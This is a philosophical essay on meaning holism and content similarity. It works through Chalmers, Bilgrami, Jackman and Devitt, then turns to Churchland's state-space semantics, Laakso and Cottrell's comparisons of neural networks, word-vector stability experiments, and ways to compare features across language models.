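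On this view, a norm of accuracy limits such mismatches, and thinkers balance that norm against the limits of memory and effort. If people follow the norm, bad mismatches will be rare. The norm does not explain why a concept refers to rhinoceroses in the first place.

Jackman's answer is more direct, because he uses the same beliefs to explain both conception and reference. A person's beliefs about water make up her conception of it, and by the Principle of Charity they also determine what "water" refers to. If the word referred to the number four, her beliefs that water is wet and falls from clouds would be false, so the principle rules out that referent.

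It does so only if the other words keep their referents. Suppose an interpreter exchanges water and the number four everywhere. He lets "water" refer to four, and lets "wet" and "falls from clouds" apply to four instead of water. Each belief that was true before the exchange is still true after it, so charity gives no reason to prefer the original assignment. Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, mentions the ease of such permutations as a difficulty for any theory that fixes all contents at once by inferential role or by the best interpretation of the thinker.

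His remedy is a theory with two tiers. The first is fairly small and contains simple, typically perceptual representations whose content does not come from inference. Other concepts get their content from inferential connections that lead back to this tier. If perception has already settled what "wet" applies to, the interpreter can no longer swap water with the number four. Lormand's atomic representations had a similar purpose, and both theories still need to explain how their basic representations get their content.

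### Primary intensions

Chalmers also has a different conception of narrow content that goes back to a method of Rudolf Carnap's. Carnap proposed finding out what a speaker means by "horse" by describing or showing her many possible cases and asking whether each one is a horse. The intension of her word is roughly the class of cases she would count as horses, allowing for mistakes. A primary intension works like a rule that takes a full enough description of how the actual world might turn out to be and gives what the word would refer to in that world.

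Oscar on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth have the same primary intension for "water". Both would apply the word to whatever clear, drinkable liquid fills the lakes around them. They refer to different liquids because their lakes contain different liquids. Narrow content and the world together determine the referent, which answers Fodor and Lepore's question. "Water" could refer to the number four only if the speaker's rule for applying the word picked out that number in her world.

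Such contents are narrow, since they depend only on what is inside the thinker, but this does not make them holistic. Chalmers holds that inferential roles ground contents but are not identical with them. Suppose Oscar learns that owls have soft feathers. His total inferential role changes, so a holist who equates content with role must say that the content of his "water" changes too. On Chalmers's account, the content changes only if Oscar would now give a different verdict about what counts as water in some possible case. His verdicts could stay the same even if every part of his role helped to ground them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that one cannot use this framework to defend holism about meaning in the way some philosophers used the older division between wide and narrow content. Chalmers is also a molecularist, who counts only a privileged part of the inferential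 role.

Two people, then, share a pattern of verdicts, which has to be idealised because real speakers make mistakes and run out of patience. *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* raises two doubts about the closely related "epistemic intensions" of Chalmers's earlier papers. The first is whether anyone has the concepts needed to describe the cases neutrally, without words like "water" whose reference differs between Earth and Twin Earth. The second is how verdicts that would require ideal reasoning could explain what people actually do.

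### Total content and local content

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Akeel Bilgrami instead distinguishes a word's aggregate content, which depends on all of a person's beliefs, from its local content, which depends only on the beliefs that matter in a particular context. Suppose a host asks whether you want sugar in your coffee. He may know about the sugar trade and you may know about tooth decay, so the aggregate content of "sugar" differs between you. But only a few beliefs bear on the question, such as that sugar is sweet and has a certain colour, texture and taste. If you both have those beliefs, the word has the same local content for both of you.

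Within a single context this resembles molecularism, since a small set of beliefs makes up the content, but the set changes with the occasion. A chemist and a cook may share a local content for "sugar" at breakfast but not in the laboratory. Bilgrami does not have to find one set of inferences that makes up the meaning of "sugar" everywhere, as Quinean critics of molecularism demand.

The proposal works less well when people tell each other something new or disagree. Suppose you say that the sugar in this bowl will dissolve only in hot coffee, and your host denies it. Whether it will dissolve is now what matters, so your belief and his denial both seem to belong to the local content. But then the two of you mean different things by "sugar", so you no longer disagree about the same proposition.

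Bilgrami excludes the disputed belief and lets the local content include only what the two parties agree on. This restores a common subject, but it removes a belief that psychology needs to explain behaviour. Your host may put the sugar into his cold coffee because he believes that it will dissolve, and a content without that belief does not explain why he does so.

Agreement is also a problem for the contextualist. Suppose two people both believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, and someone asks them to name a product that comes from a single type of plant. Their shared belief is relevant, so on the contextualist view it helps determine what "sugar" means for them in that conversation. Their answer "sugar" then seems bound to be correct, although they are mistaken. To allow for shared error, the contextualist needs something beyond the speakers' agreement to determine what the word applies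 to.

The speakers can share the belief that sugar is sweet only if they also mean the same thing by "sweet", so local contents lead to the same regress as Lormand's units.

### Many patterns of use, one meaning

Moderate holists think that every belief helps determine meaning, but they limit how much difference each one makes. Jackman compares meanings to final grades, since two students can have different marks throughout and both finish with a B. The function from marks to grades is many-to-one because different sets of marks can give the same grade, whereas radical holists take the function from beliefs to meanings to be one-to-one.

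A toy version of charity illustrates the difference. Suppose a speaker uses the word "camel", which can refer only to camels or llamas. She accepts or rejects each of three sentences, weighted by how central her view of it is to her: "camels have humps" (3), "camels live in Arabia" (2) and "people ride camels" (2). In this example, all three are true of camels and false of llamas. Each sentence she accepts adds its weight to the score for camels, each one she rejects adds its weight to the score for llamas, and the higher score determines what she means.

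| Has humps (3) | Lives in Arabia (2) | People ride it (2) | Camels : llamas | "Camel" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | 7 : 0 | Camels |
| Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | 5 : 2 | Camels |
| Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | 5 : 2 | Camels |
| Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | 4 : 3 | Camels |
| Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | 3 : 4 | Llamas |
| Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | 2 : 5 | Llamas |
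| Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | 2 : 5 | Llamas |
| Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 0 : 7 | Llamas |

The eight patterns of belief yield only two meanings. A speaker in the top row can give up any one belief and still mean camels. Each belief still helps determine the meaning, though. For example, giving up the belief about riding changes the meaning for someone who already denies that camels live in Arabia. According to Jackman, real beliefs can likewise help determine a meaning even if changing one has no immediate effect, and enough changes in minor beliefs can occasionally change what a word means.

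How much two belief systems overlap is an uncertain guide to whether they share a meaning, because that depends on where the boundary lies. In the table, the speakers in the second and third rows disagree about two sentences but mean the same thing, while the speakers in the third and fifth rows disagree about only one and mean different things.

The toy example treats "hump", "Arabia" and "ride" as words with settled meanings. In the full theory, charity has to assign referents to all the words together, and the permutations yield several assignments that make equally many beliefs true. Moderate holism explains how meanings can stay stable when beliefs change, but Jackman still needs a reason to choose one of these assignments.

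Jackman's finer-grained conceptions do change with belief. Like two-factor theorists, he would compare conceptions by counting the beliefs with the same truth conditions, but doing so does not commit him to an atomistic theory of reference.

### Devitt's localism

Michael Devitt, by contrast, denies that all of a person's beliefs contribute. In *Precis of Coming to Our Senses* (1997), he defends a form of molecularism that he calls localism. He uses the purposes for which people ascribe meanings as a principled way to choose which inferences count. We say that Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy to explain Ralph's behavior or to learn something about Ortcutt. For Devitt, a property of the kind we specify after "believes that" is a meaning if having it lets a thought serve one of those purposes.

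Devitt argues that only local properties, which depend on few of a word's connections, serve the purposes of explaining behaviour and conveying information well. People ascribe beliefs about wheels both to engineers and to those who know nothing of mechanics, and beliefs about Cicero both to his acquaintances and to readers of modern philosophy. The believers in each case share no large set of inferences, yet the ascriptions still serve both purposes. Devitt also compares meanings to economic properties. If being a capitalist depended on the whole state of the world economy, economists would need a new property for every moment and could never apply the word to two countries.

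This is good evidence that people want meanings that many thinkers can share, but weaker evidence that they have them. A holist like Becker, who thinks communication succeeds without shared meanings, would explain the success of the ascriptions differently. Devitt himself calls the conclusion only probable.

Like Lormand, he gives a word more than one meaning. He writes that "a token has more than one meaning", where a token is a particular occurrence of a word in speech or thought, and that "tokens really do have many meanings". He distinguishes at least three kinds for names and similar expressions:

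- Referring to an object in a particular way. On one reading, "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" is true only if Ralph thinks of Ortcutt in the way that goes with the name "Ortcutt".
- Referring to an object that the thinker has in mind. "Ortcutt is such that Ralph believes him to be a spy" does not require that name, but Ralph must be thinking of Ortcutt in particular.
- Simply referring to an object. Ralph, now a detective, sees how someone killed Smith and concludes that Smith's murderer is insane. He has no suspect. The murderer is a mobster called Big Felix, whose girlfriend reads about the case and says, "Ralph believes that Big Felix is insane." She is right, although Ralph would not put it that way.

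Ralph and the girlfriend share one kind of meaning because they both refer to Big Felix. But they refer to him in different ways, since Ralph thinks of him only as Smith's murderer.

All these meanings concern reference. Devitt rejects two-factor theories because he finds no evidence that people ascribe a role that does not help determine reference. On his view, a way of referring to water cannot also be a way of referring to a number, so the puzzle about the number four does not arise in the same form. Some ways of referring are descriptive and involve links to other words, while others are causal, such as a historical chain that connects a name with its bearer.

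The causal links matter for stability because a change could spread from word to word even if only a few inferences constitute each meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about restricted sets of inferences in general. Devitt points out that descriptions explain the reference of some words only by using others, so a naturalistic theory needs some words with direct causal relations to the world. But he offers a programme, not a finished theory, and admits that he says very little to explain reference. He also relies on the long success of ordinary talk about belief, while researchers who label directions in a network have no comparable record.

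*Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* finds a principled basis for localism in cognitive psychology rather than ordinary talk. Successful models in that field treat a concept as a small structure of features. A model of someone's concept of a cat might include the information that hunger causes scratching and happiness causes purring, but leave out most of what she believes about cats. The paper calls such a concept "portable" because it can remain the same concept in different belief systems. Its causal role may still vary, since that role also depends on the processes that use the structure. The structure must ultimately be built from primitive features whose content does not depend on other concepts, so this form of localism needs an atomistic account of those features.

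The theories can be compared by what each lets two different systems have in common.

| Theory | What two systems can share | What may still differ | Main unpaid cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor theory (Field, Block) | Reference and truth conditions | Role inside the system | An account of what joins role to reference |
| Primary intensions (Chalmers) | Idealised verdicts about possible cases | Total inferential role, and reference where environments differ | An account of the first tier, and of how ideal verdicts explain real behaviour |
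| Local content (Bilgrami) | The beliefs relevant on one occasion | Aggregate content | Disagreement about the relevant belief itself |
| Moderate holism (Jackman) | Referents that all of a thinker's beliefs help to fix | Finer-grained conceptions | A reason to prefer one of several equally charitable assignments |
| Localism (Devitt) | Reference, and sometimes a way of referring | Most inferences and beliefs | A theory of reference, including its causal forms |

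## Similar meanings in place of identical ones

Each theory in the table depends on two systems having something exactly in common. A holist who doubts that they do can accept similar contents instead of identical ones. Harman and Block recommended this but didn't specify the dimensions along which meanings are similar. The philosopher Paul Churchland thought that neural networks provide those dimensions. In his theory, state-space semantics, a concept's content is its position in an activation space, and the closer two concepts' positions are, the more similar their contents.

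### Content as position

*Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) describes one of Churchland's examples, a network by Garrison Cottrell that learned to recognise faces. Its input was the brightness of each pixel in a 64-by-64 photograph. Its output units indicated whether the photograph showed a face, whether the face was a man's or a woman's, and which of eleven people it belonged to. Each photograph produced a point in the activation space of a hidden layer between input and output. After training, faces occupied one region of this space and other scenes another. Men's and women's faces occupied separate parts of the face region, and faces of ambiguous gender fell on the boundary.

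Averaging the points for one category gives its prototype. For Churchland, the distances between prototypes reflect how alike the categories are, and an item's distance from its own prototype reflects how typical it is. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, credit this kind of view with explaining why different people's judgements of similarity tend to agree, why people identify a word faster just after a related one, and why they treat some members of a category as more typical than others.

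In his earlier work, Churchland held that a point gets its content from its coordinates, so each axis had to stand for some property, such as the amount of light in one range of wavelengths. By 1998, he held that a point gets its content from its position relative to other points that have content, together with its causal relations to stable features of the environment (quoted in Shea 2003, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*). The later view is better suited to comparing networks because it does not require their axes to correspond.

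### The same dimensions

Fodor and Lepore first attacked state-space semantics in a 1992 book. They argued that closeness in a space means similarity of content only if the space has the right dimensions. In a space of faces, for example, one axis might stand for the width of the nose. If we replace it with an axis for the weight of the face's owner, the distances no longer predict which faces look alike. So before we can say that your concept and mine occupy similar positions, we must establish that our spaces have the same dimensions. But the dimensions stand for properties, so we have to ask when two dimensions have the same meaning. Fodor and Lepore call this "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again", in a passage that Laakso and Cottrell quote.

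Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, also ask what gives a dimension its meaning. If the concept of an apple gets its content partly from its place on an axis for redness, the axis cannot get its content from its relation to apples. Placing redness in a further space only postpones the question. As they understand him, Churchland answers that causal relations to red things give the axis its content. They reply that if a causal relation is enough for redness, he needs a reason why a causal relation to dogs is not enough for the concept of a dog, since with that relation the concept would not need a position in a space.

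A defender of the space could reply that it captures fine-grained differences in meaning that reference misses, as two-factor theorists say conceptual role does. That would be a reason to keep the space, but something outside it would still have to give its dimensions their content.

### Nebraska and Guadalajara

The problem becomes worse when two thinkers know different things. Philosophers use the term "collateral information" for the beliefs a person has about something beyond those the concept requires. Because people have different histories, they have different collateral information about almost everything. The challenge is to explain how their concepts can still be similar, without assuming that we can already separate collateral beliefs from those that make up the concept.

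In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space then has a dimension that mine lacks, nearness to Guadalajara. Most people would say we have much the same concept of Nebraska, but Churchland's theory defines similarity only for points with coordinates on the same dimensions.

Another of their examples shows why we can't simply compare the dimensions that both thinkers have. Suppose my concept of a rock has coordinates for hardness, darkness and heaviness, say (9, 6, 8). Yours has the same three coordinates and a fourth for how alive a thing is, where you give rocks a 7, well above turtles. The distance between our concepts on the three common dimensions is zero, but it seems wrong to call them the same, or even very similar, given how alive you think rocks are. We also can't fill in my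 missing coordinate with a zero. That would make the distance 7, but it would credit me with the belief that rocks are not alive at all, when I have no view on the matter.

So a match on part of a space can cease to be a match once we consider the rest. The extra dimension seems harmless in the Nebraska case but not in the rock case. Treating the two cases differently requires a principle, and the geometry does not provide one. This is the molecularist's old difficulty in choosing which inferences count. Even thinkers with the same dimensions may weight them differently. One may think that being well read matters for philosophers but hardly at all for engineers, and another may think the reverse.

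### Comparing tables of distances

Laakso and Cottrell accept that relations among representations determine their meanings, but deny that nobody can compare the relations in two different spaces. They compare the distances within one network with the distances within the other, in three steps:

1. Present the same m items to both networks and record the activation vector that each item produces in each hidden layer.
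2. Within each network, calculate the straight-line distance between every pair of vectors. This gives m(m − 1)/2 distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. The result is 1 if the distances in one network rise and fall in exact proportion with those in the other, and around 0 if they have no linear relation.

Each of these distances is measured within a single network, so the two networks' axes need not correspond or even be equal in number. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a space doesn't change the distances within it, and stretching it evenly doesn't change the correlation. A network with a rotated activation space, like the one described earlier, would therefore have a correlation of 1 with the original.

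Suppose that network X has two hidden units and network Y has three, and that we show both of them a crimson, a scarlet and a navy sample. They respond with these activation vectors:

| Sample | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| Crimson | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Scarlet | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Navy | (0.5, 3.97) | (6, 5.20, 1) |

Apart from the zeros for crimson, the vectors have little in common. Their distances, after rounding, are:

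| Pair | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| Crimson and scarlet | 1 | 2 |
| Crimson and navy | 4 | 8 |
| Scarlet and navy | 4 | 8 |

The mean distance is 3 in X and 6 in Y. The deviations from the mean are −2, 1 and 1 in X, and −4, 2 and 2 in Y. The products of the paired deviations add up to 8 + 2 + 2 = 12. The squared deviations add up to 6 in X and 24 in Y, and the square root of 6 × 24 is also 12. The correlation is 12/12 = 1, a perfect match.

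The similarity score depends on the formula. Churchland's own measure, which Townsend sets out, divides the difference between the two distances for each pair by their sum, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. Here each pair gives 1/3, so the similarity is only 2/3, because the formula lowers the score when the scales differ. Correlation has the opposite fault of being too lenient, and a perfect score means little with only three items. Distances of 7, 8 and 8 would also correlate perfectly with 1, 4 and 4, although they form a nearly equilateral triangle in which crimson is almost as far from scarlet as from navy.

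The method also requires us to know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. Suppose a third network has the distances 4, 1 and 4, so that crimson is close to navy instead of scarlet. Its three points form the same triangle as X's, but the correlation is −0.5. We can detect the difference only because we know which sample produced each point. The samples therefore serve as an anchor, something that both systems are already known to share.

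### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were measurements of the light from each sample, taken at regular intervals across the visible spectrum. In the first experiment, they encoded the samples in four ways, which they compare to the sense organs of different species.

| Encoding | How a sample reaches the network | Input units |
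|---|---|---|
| Real | Twelve light readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 12 |
| Binary | The same twelve readings as eight-digit binary numbers | 96 |
| Gaussian | Each of the twelve readings as a bump of activity across five units | 60 |
| Sequential | The sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit | 3 |

For each encoding, they trained five networks, each with three hidden units and its own random starting weights. They then compared the networks' distances between samples for all 196,251 pairs. These distances always correlated above 0.87 for networks with the same encoding. For networks with different encodings, the correlation was above 0.8 if neither used the sequential encoding and somewhat lower if one did.

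In the second experiment they varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10, using only the sequential encoding and a fuller version of the real one with 61 readings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten correlated with one another at an average of 0.934 with both encodings. Ten further networks with five hidden units each, which differed only in their starting weights, averaged 0.929 for the real encoding and 0.944 for the sequential. The hidden layers had not simply copied the input, since the distances between their patterns correlated with the distances between the input patterns at only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential.

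This is good evidence that networks with different numbers of units can arrange the same items in much the same way. The evidence about different "species" is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs had nearly the same distances before any training, and the binary ones correlated with both at about 0.6, although Laakso and Cottrell had expected the input encodings to differ greatly. Only the sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the others. In the second experiment, networks using it correlated with networks using the real encoding at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training is the likely reason.

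The sequential encoding may also have given the networks too little information. The list was sorted by colour, with the first 115 samples red and the next 120 yellow, so a sample's number was a guide to its category but presumably contained little information about shade, such as how close a given purple is to blue. If so, two networks could give a sample the same label without placing it similarly among the other samples.

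Laakso and Cottrell published a longer account in 2000. According to Townsend, networks with the same encoding correlated above 0.9 in that account, and networks with different encodings also agreed, again except for those with the sequential encoding. He repeated all the experiments and got similar results. He describes the measure as an ordinary correlation, while Shea describes a statistic that compares only the rank order of the distances. Both range from −1 to 1, but comparing ranks would ignore more of the geometry.

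Townsend's experiments with faces show that a high correlation can be misleading. He trained networks to identify people in two sets of photographs, one of ten people and one of fifteen. For networks with between 5 and 25 hidden units, the correlation over all pairs of photographs averaged 0.83 for the first set and 0.74 for the second. When he compared only the distances between prototypes, one for each person, the average correlation was 0.07 for both sets. The networks all placed photographs of the same person close together, as the task required, but differed in which people they placed near each other. With 80 hidden units, the correlation between prototypes rose to about 0.8, so the result for small networks may not hold for larger ones. The colour networks also had to separate categories, which may explain part of their similarity.

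Comparisons of this kind have since become common. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed one for relating brain activity to computational models, and researchers now compare large models with one another in similar ways. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about the systems' mechanisms.

### What the colour networks already shared

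Churchland called the colour experiments a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused neural space, whose axes are neurons, with semantic space, whose axes are properties that a thinker represents things as having. They say the experiments show at most that creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, much as valves and transistors can both be amplifiers. But they had asked how minds with different beliefs can have similar concepts.

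Shea thinks that this reply misidentifies the vehicles, which he takes to be clusters of points rather than individual hidden units. If each hidden unit stood for a property, adding a unit would add a semantic dimension, and networks of different sizes could not have the same contents. But a network with three hidden units and one with ten may each have a cluster for red samples, and the two clusters can then have the same content. A cluster's content depends on what its samples have in common and on the network's task. The distances between clusters help distinguish the vehicles but are not part of what they represent. Shea therefore holds that, among networks trained in the same environment, a high score on the distance test is sufficient for shared content but far from necessary.

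Shea's proposal answers the point about neurons, but only by giving up the idea that a concept's content depends on its relations to other concepts. Anyone who keeps that idea must still deal with collateral information. In *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003), Calvo Garzón objected that the simulations do not meet this challenge. As Shea reports the argument, systems trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, would almost certainly end up with different arrangements of points.

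Calvo Garzón's claim about order seems too strong. In their second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell reshuffled the samples in each round of training, and networks with the same encoding still correlated at about 0.93. But Calvo Garzón is right about the samples. Every colour network learned from the same list and had to produce the same five labels. The networks differed in their starting weights, size and encoding, much as people's brains might differ, but the challenge concerns people with different experiences.

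His objection counts against the experiments more than against the method. Two networks' tables of distances can be compared as long as both networks are tested on the same items, even if they were trained on different ones. A researcher could train one network on reds, yellows and greens and another on greens, blues and purples, then show both the same fifty greens. If the distances among the greens still agreed, that would be evidence that different collateral information had not affected this part of the space. The colour experiments did not include such a test.

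### Adding text to a language model

Grindrod and colleagues come closer to the challenge because they change the text a model learns from. They built word vectors from a body of text, added more text, rebuilt the vectors, and looked at which words had moved. They distinguish absolute instability, which is change in the positions of the points, from differential instability, which is change in their relative distances. Rotating the whole space produces absolute instability but no differential instability. On their view, only differential instability matters for communication, because a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and not in its coordinates.

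Grindrod and colleagues use this view to answer the objection about dimensions. Fodor and Lepore imagined axes that stand for properties such as blueness, and asked what makes those properties the basic ones. In a table of counts, like the earlier one for "dog", "cat" and "bird", an axis stands for a fact about text, not a meaning. In word vectors from a neural network, an axis doesn't stand for either. The theorist must still decide how many dimensions to have, but Grindrod and colleagues treat this as a practical question that testing the model's performance can settle. They compare models with different numbers of dimensions by looking at each word's nearest neighbours, the words whose vectors are most similar to its own.

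Their first model used Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only about 5,300 different ones. For each word, they counted the other words that occurred within ten places on either side. They then added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has just under 1,500 words. Their second model used Word2vec, a small network that learns word vectors by predicting a missing word from the words around it. They trained one network on about 143 million words from Wikipedia and a second on the same articles plus the entire Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added about 21 million words, or 15 per cent.

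They report the neighbours of two words in each case, one rare and one common in the original text:

| Word | Uses in original text | Uses in added text | Listed neighbours that stayed on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "glass" | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| "know" | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9, in the same order |
| "atomism" | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |
| "can" | Very common | Very common | 10 of 10, with the last two exchanged |

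In Stein's novel the nearest words to "glass" were "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade". Adding Hemingway's story, which is set in a café, changed them to "saucer", "waiter" and "table". The similarity of "know" to "understand" rose only from 0.95231 to 0.95284. Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word's resistance to change is roughly proportional to how frequently and consistently people use it. They also think well-established words keep rarer ones stable. This might explain why "atomism" kept seven of its ten neighbours even though the encyclopedia contained over seventy times as many uses of it as the Wikipedia articles.

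The conclusion is plausible, and Grindrod and colleagues cite other researchers who found that larger bodies of text tend to give more stable vectors. But four words can only illustrate the conclusion, and these examples do not separate frequency from consistency. Word2vec starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same text gives somewhat different vectors. Since they describe only one model for each body of text, we cannot tell how much of the change in "atomism" came from the encyclopedia.

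"Know" also did not quite stay the same by their own standard. Its similarity to "understand" is a relation between two words, so any change in it, however small, is a differential change. The meaning is the same only if we ignore the exact similarities and keep just the list of neighbours. This mapping from similarities to neighbours is a many-to-one function of the kind Jackman described. The holist gains stability by choosing a coarser description, but someone could always choose a finer one on which "know" has changed.

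### Neighbours in two vocabularies

In both experiments, the second body of text included all of the first. The two models were therefore more like one person before and after some reading than like two strangers. Strangers may lack many of each other's words, as models A and B did in the "bird" example.

Suppose the five nearest neighbours of "bird" in A are "feather", "wing", "nest", "egg" and "sparrow". B also contains "penguin" and "poultry", which A lacks, and its five nearest neighbours are "penguin", "feather", "poultry", "wing" and "nest". The lists share three words. If we remove those two extra words from B, "egg" and "sparrow" move up into its list, and all five neighbours match. Grindrod and colleagues favour something like the second comparison. They draw on the philosopher Mary Hesse's idea that communication takes place in the "intersections" of two people's networks, which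 contain the words and connections that both people have.

This gives a sensible result for penguins, but it may remove too much. If B has learned mostly from a meat company's accounts, the twenty nearest neighbours of its "bird" might all be trade terms that A lacks. Once we remove them, the remaining neighbours might still be "feather", "wing", "nest", "egg" and "sparrow". We would then report a perfect match, even though "bird" belongs with wild animals in A and with cuts of meat in B. The same problem arose with the rock that is livelier than a turtle. We count every difference in collateral information against the match if we keep all the words, and none if we remove those that only one model has. The lists of neighbours do not show which differences ought to count.

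A French model would cause a more basic problem. The neighbours of "oiseau" might include "plume", "aile" and "nid", none of which is on the English list. We could match them to "feather", "wing" and "nest" only because we already know the translations. Grindrod and colleagues could match neighbours by spelling because both their models had learned from English text. Spelling is therefore the anchor in their experiments, as the colour samples were for Laakso and Cottrell, but it is less reliable, since the German word "Gift", for example, means "poison".

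Without an anchor, one could look for the pairing of words that makes the two tables of distances agree best. Sometimes more than one pairing fits equally well, although Churchland expected that there would usually be only one good way to fit two such shapes together. In the example of networks X and Y, crimson and scarlet are equally far from navy, so pairing X's crimson with Y's scarlet and X's scarlet with Y's crimson still gives a correlation of 1. A large vocabulary probably forms a much less regular shape than three colours do, but one would have to check whether it is irregular enough to leave only one good pairing.

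### Similar enough for what?

Even with a satisfactory measure of similarity, one could doubt that similar meanings can replace identical ones. Fodor and Lepore's first objection concerns truth. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but the sentence is not true if Nixon is only in a coma. A theory that assigned "dead" only a range of similar properties would get the truth conditions wrong. A two-factor theorist can avoid this problem by keeping reference exact and requiring only that roles be similar.

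Their argument about explanation is harder to avoid. We explain what people do by combining their beliefs and desires, which works only if the same content occurs in both. Someone who wants a diamond and believes that a certain shop sells zircons may have no reason to go there, however similar the two stones are. A landscape with a tiger in it may closely resemble the same landscape without one, but an animal's life can depend on telling them apart.

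Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge that they do not say how similar two meanings must be for communication to succeed. They suggest that success may come in degrees. For example, a host might ask whether you like peas. You say yes, and he serves marrowfat peas, which you dislike. You and he understood "peas" a little differently, but neither of you noticed until he served them. Alternatively, there may be a threshold of similarity, which researchers would have to find by observing when speakers complain of being misunderstood.

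Both suggestions are reasonable for conversation, but on neither is a single similarity score enough for explanation. Fodor and Lepore point out that it can matter in which respect two things are similar. A correlation of 0.93 between two colour networks doesn't show whether the remaining differences lie among shades of green or at the border between green and blue, where they could lead the networks to give the same sample different names.

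## What a feature in a network could mean, taken part by part

One way to find out how two features are alike is to divide what a feature could mean into parts and test each part separately. This applies Lormand's proposal to neural networks, with a feature in place of the symbol and the parts in place of his units. The link is a reconstruction, since Lormand wrote about representations in minds, and the researchers who have measured these properties of features were trying to label the features or control models, not to test a theory of meaning.

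### Four parts and their tests

A feature a in model A and a feature b in model B can be compared part by part. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that a feature's role depends both on how inputs activate it (its input side) and on how its activity changes the model's output (its output side). Holism suggests a third part, the relational profile, which consists of the feature's similarities to other features of the same model. Functionalism suggests a fourth, the causal role, which is the feature's place in the model's internal computation.

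To compare input sides, a researcher gives both models the same inputs, records how active each feature is on each input, and calculates the correlation between the two lists of activations.

For the output side, she looks at tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The model gives every token a score called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. Amplifying a feature changes these scores. If u lists the changes from amplifying a, and v lists the changes to the same tokens from amplifying b, the cosine of u and v measures how similar the effects are.

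The relational test requires the researcher to have already matched some features of A with features of B. She measures how similar a is to each matched feature in A, and how similar b is to its partner in B, then correlates the two lists of similarities. The test applies Laakso and Cottrell's method to one point at a time.

To test whether features a and b play the same causal role, a researcher removes what a contributes to A's activation vector, inserts what b contributes on the same input, and checks whether the rest of A works as before. Because the two models use different coordinates, she first needs a map from B's activation space to A's.

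| Part | Test of sameness | What the comparison takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Input side | Correlation of activations | The same inputs |
| Output side | Cosine of the effects on logits | The same output tokens and prompts |
| Relational profile | Correlation of similarities to matched features | The matches |
| Causal role | Replacement of one feature by the other | A map between the activation spaces |

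### Two features that respond to the same passages

Suppose that both models read six passages of text, and that the two features respond as follows:

| Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature a | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Feature b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The average activation is 2 for a and 2/3 for b. The products of the paired deviations add up to 10, and the squared deviations add up to 30 for a and 10/3 for b. The correlation is therefore 10/√(30 × 10/3) = 1. This also follows directly from the fact that a's activation is always three times b's.

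Suppose that amplifying a changes the logits of "bird", "wing" and "Twitter" by (2, 1, 0), while amplifying b changes them by (0, 1, 2). The dot product is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 and both vectors have length √5, so the cosine is 1/5 = 0.2. The features are the same on the input side and mostly different on the output side. Someone who read only the passages that activate these features would label both "bird", although a leads its model to write about birds and b leads its model to write about a social network. Averaging the input score of 1 and the output score of 0.2 would give 0.6 and hide the difference in output.

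The example also shows that a replacement test of causal role has to carry over b's own contribution. Suppose a researcher multiplies b's activation by three and feeds it into A along a's direction. A would behave exactly as before, but this would not show that b can do a's job, because she would have copied only the strength of b's activity on each passage and kept a's effects.

The perfect correlation on the input side describes only the six passages chosen, and it may not hold for others. Suppose a seventh passage, about the company Twitter, activates b to 2 but leaves a at 0. The correlation over all seven passages then falls to about 0.61.

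### Why no test measures reference

Lormand added a symbol's referent to the list of its meanings, and one could do the same for features. Feature a, for example, might refer to birds, though none of the four tests would establish this directly.

The input test compares activity on passages of text. Two features with a correlation of 1 may both respond to birds, to the word "bird", or to the style of field guides, and the test can't tell which. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that SAE features can sharply separate reasoning from other text while encoding only a shallow cue. If two models rely on the same cue, their features will agree even if neither represents reasoning. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* raises the same problem for a vision model that seems to detect dogs but might only detect fluffy-looking things.

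A researcher could rule out some of these readings with more varied inputs, such as photographs of shaved dogs or arguments written without the usual words for arguing. But the atomist's problem of error remains, since the correlation doesn't distinguish mistaken activations from correct ones.

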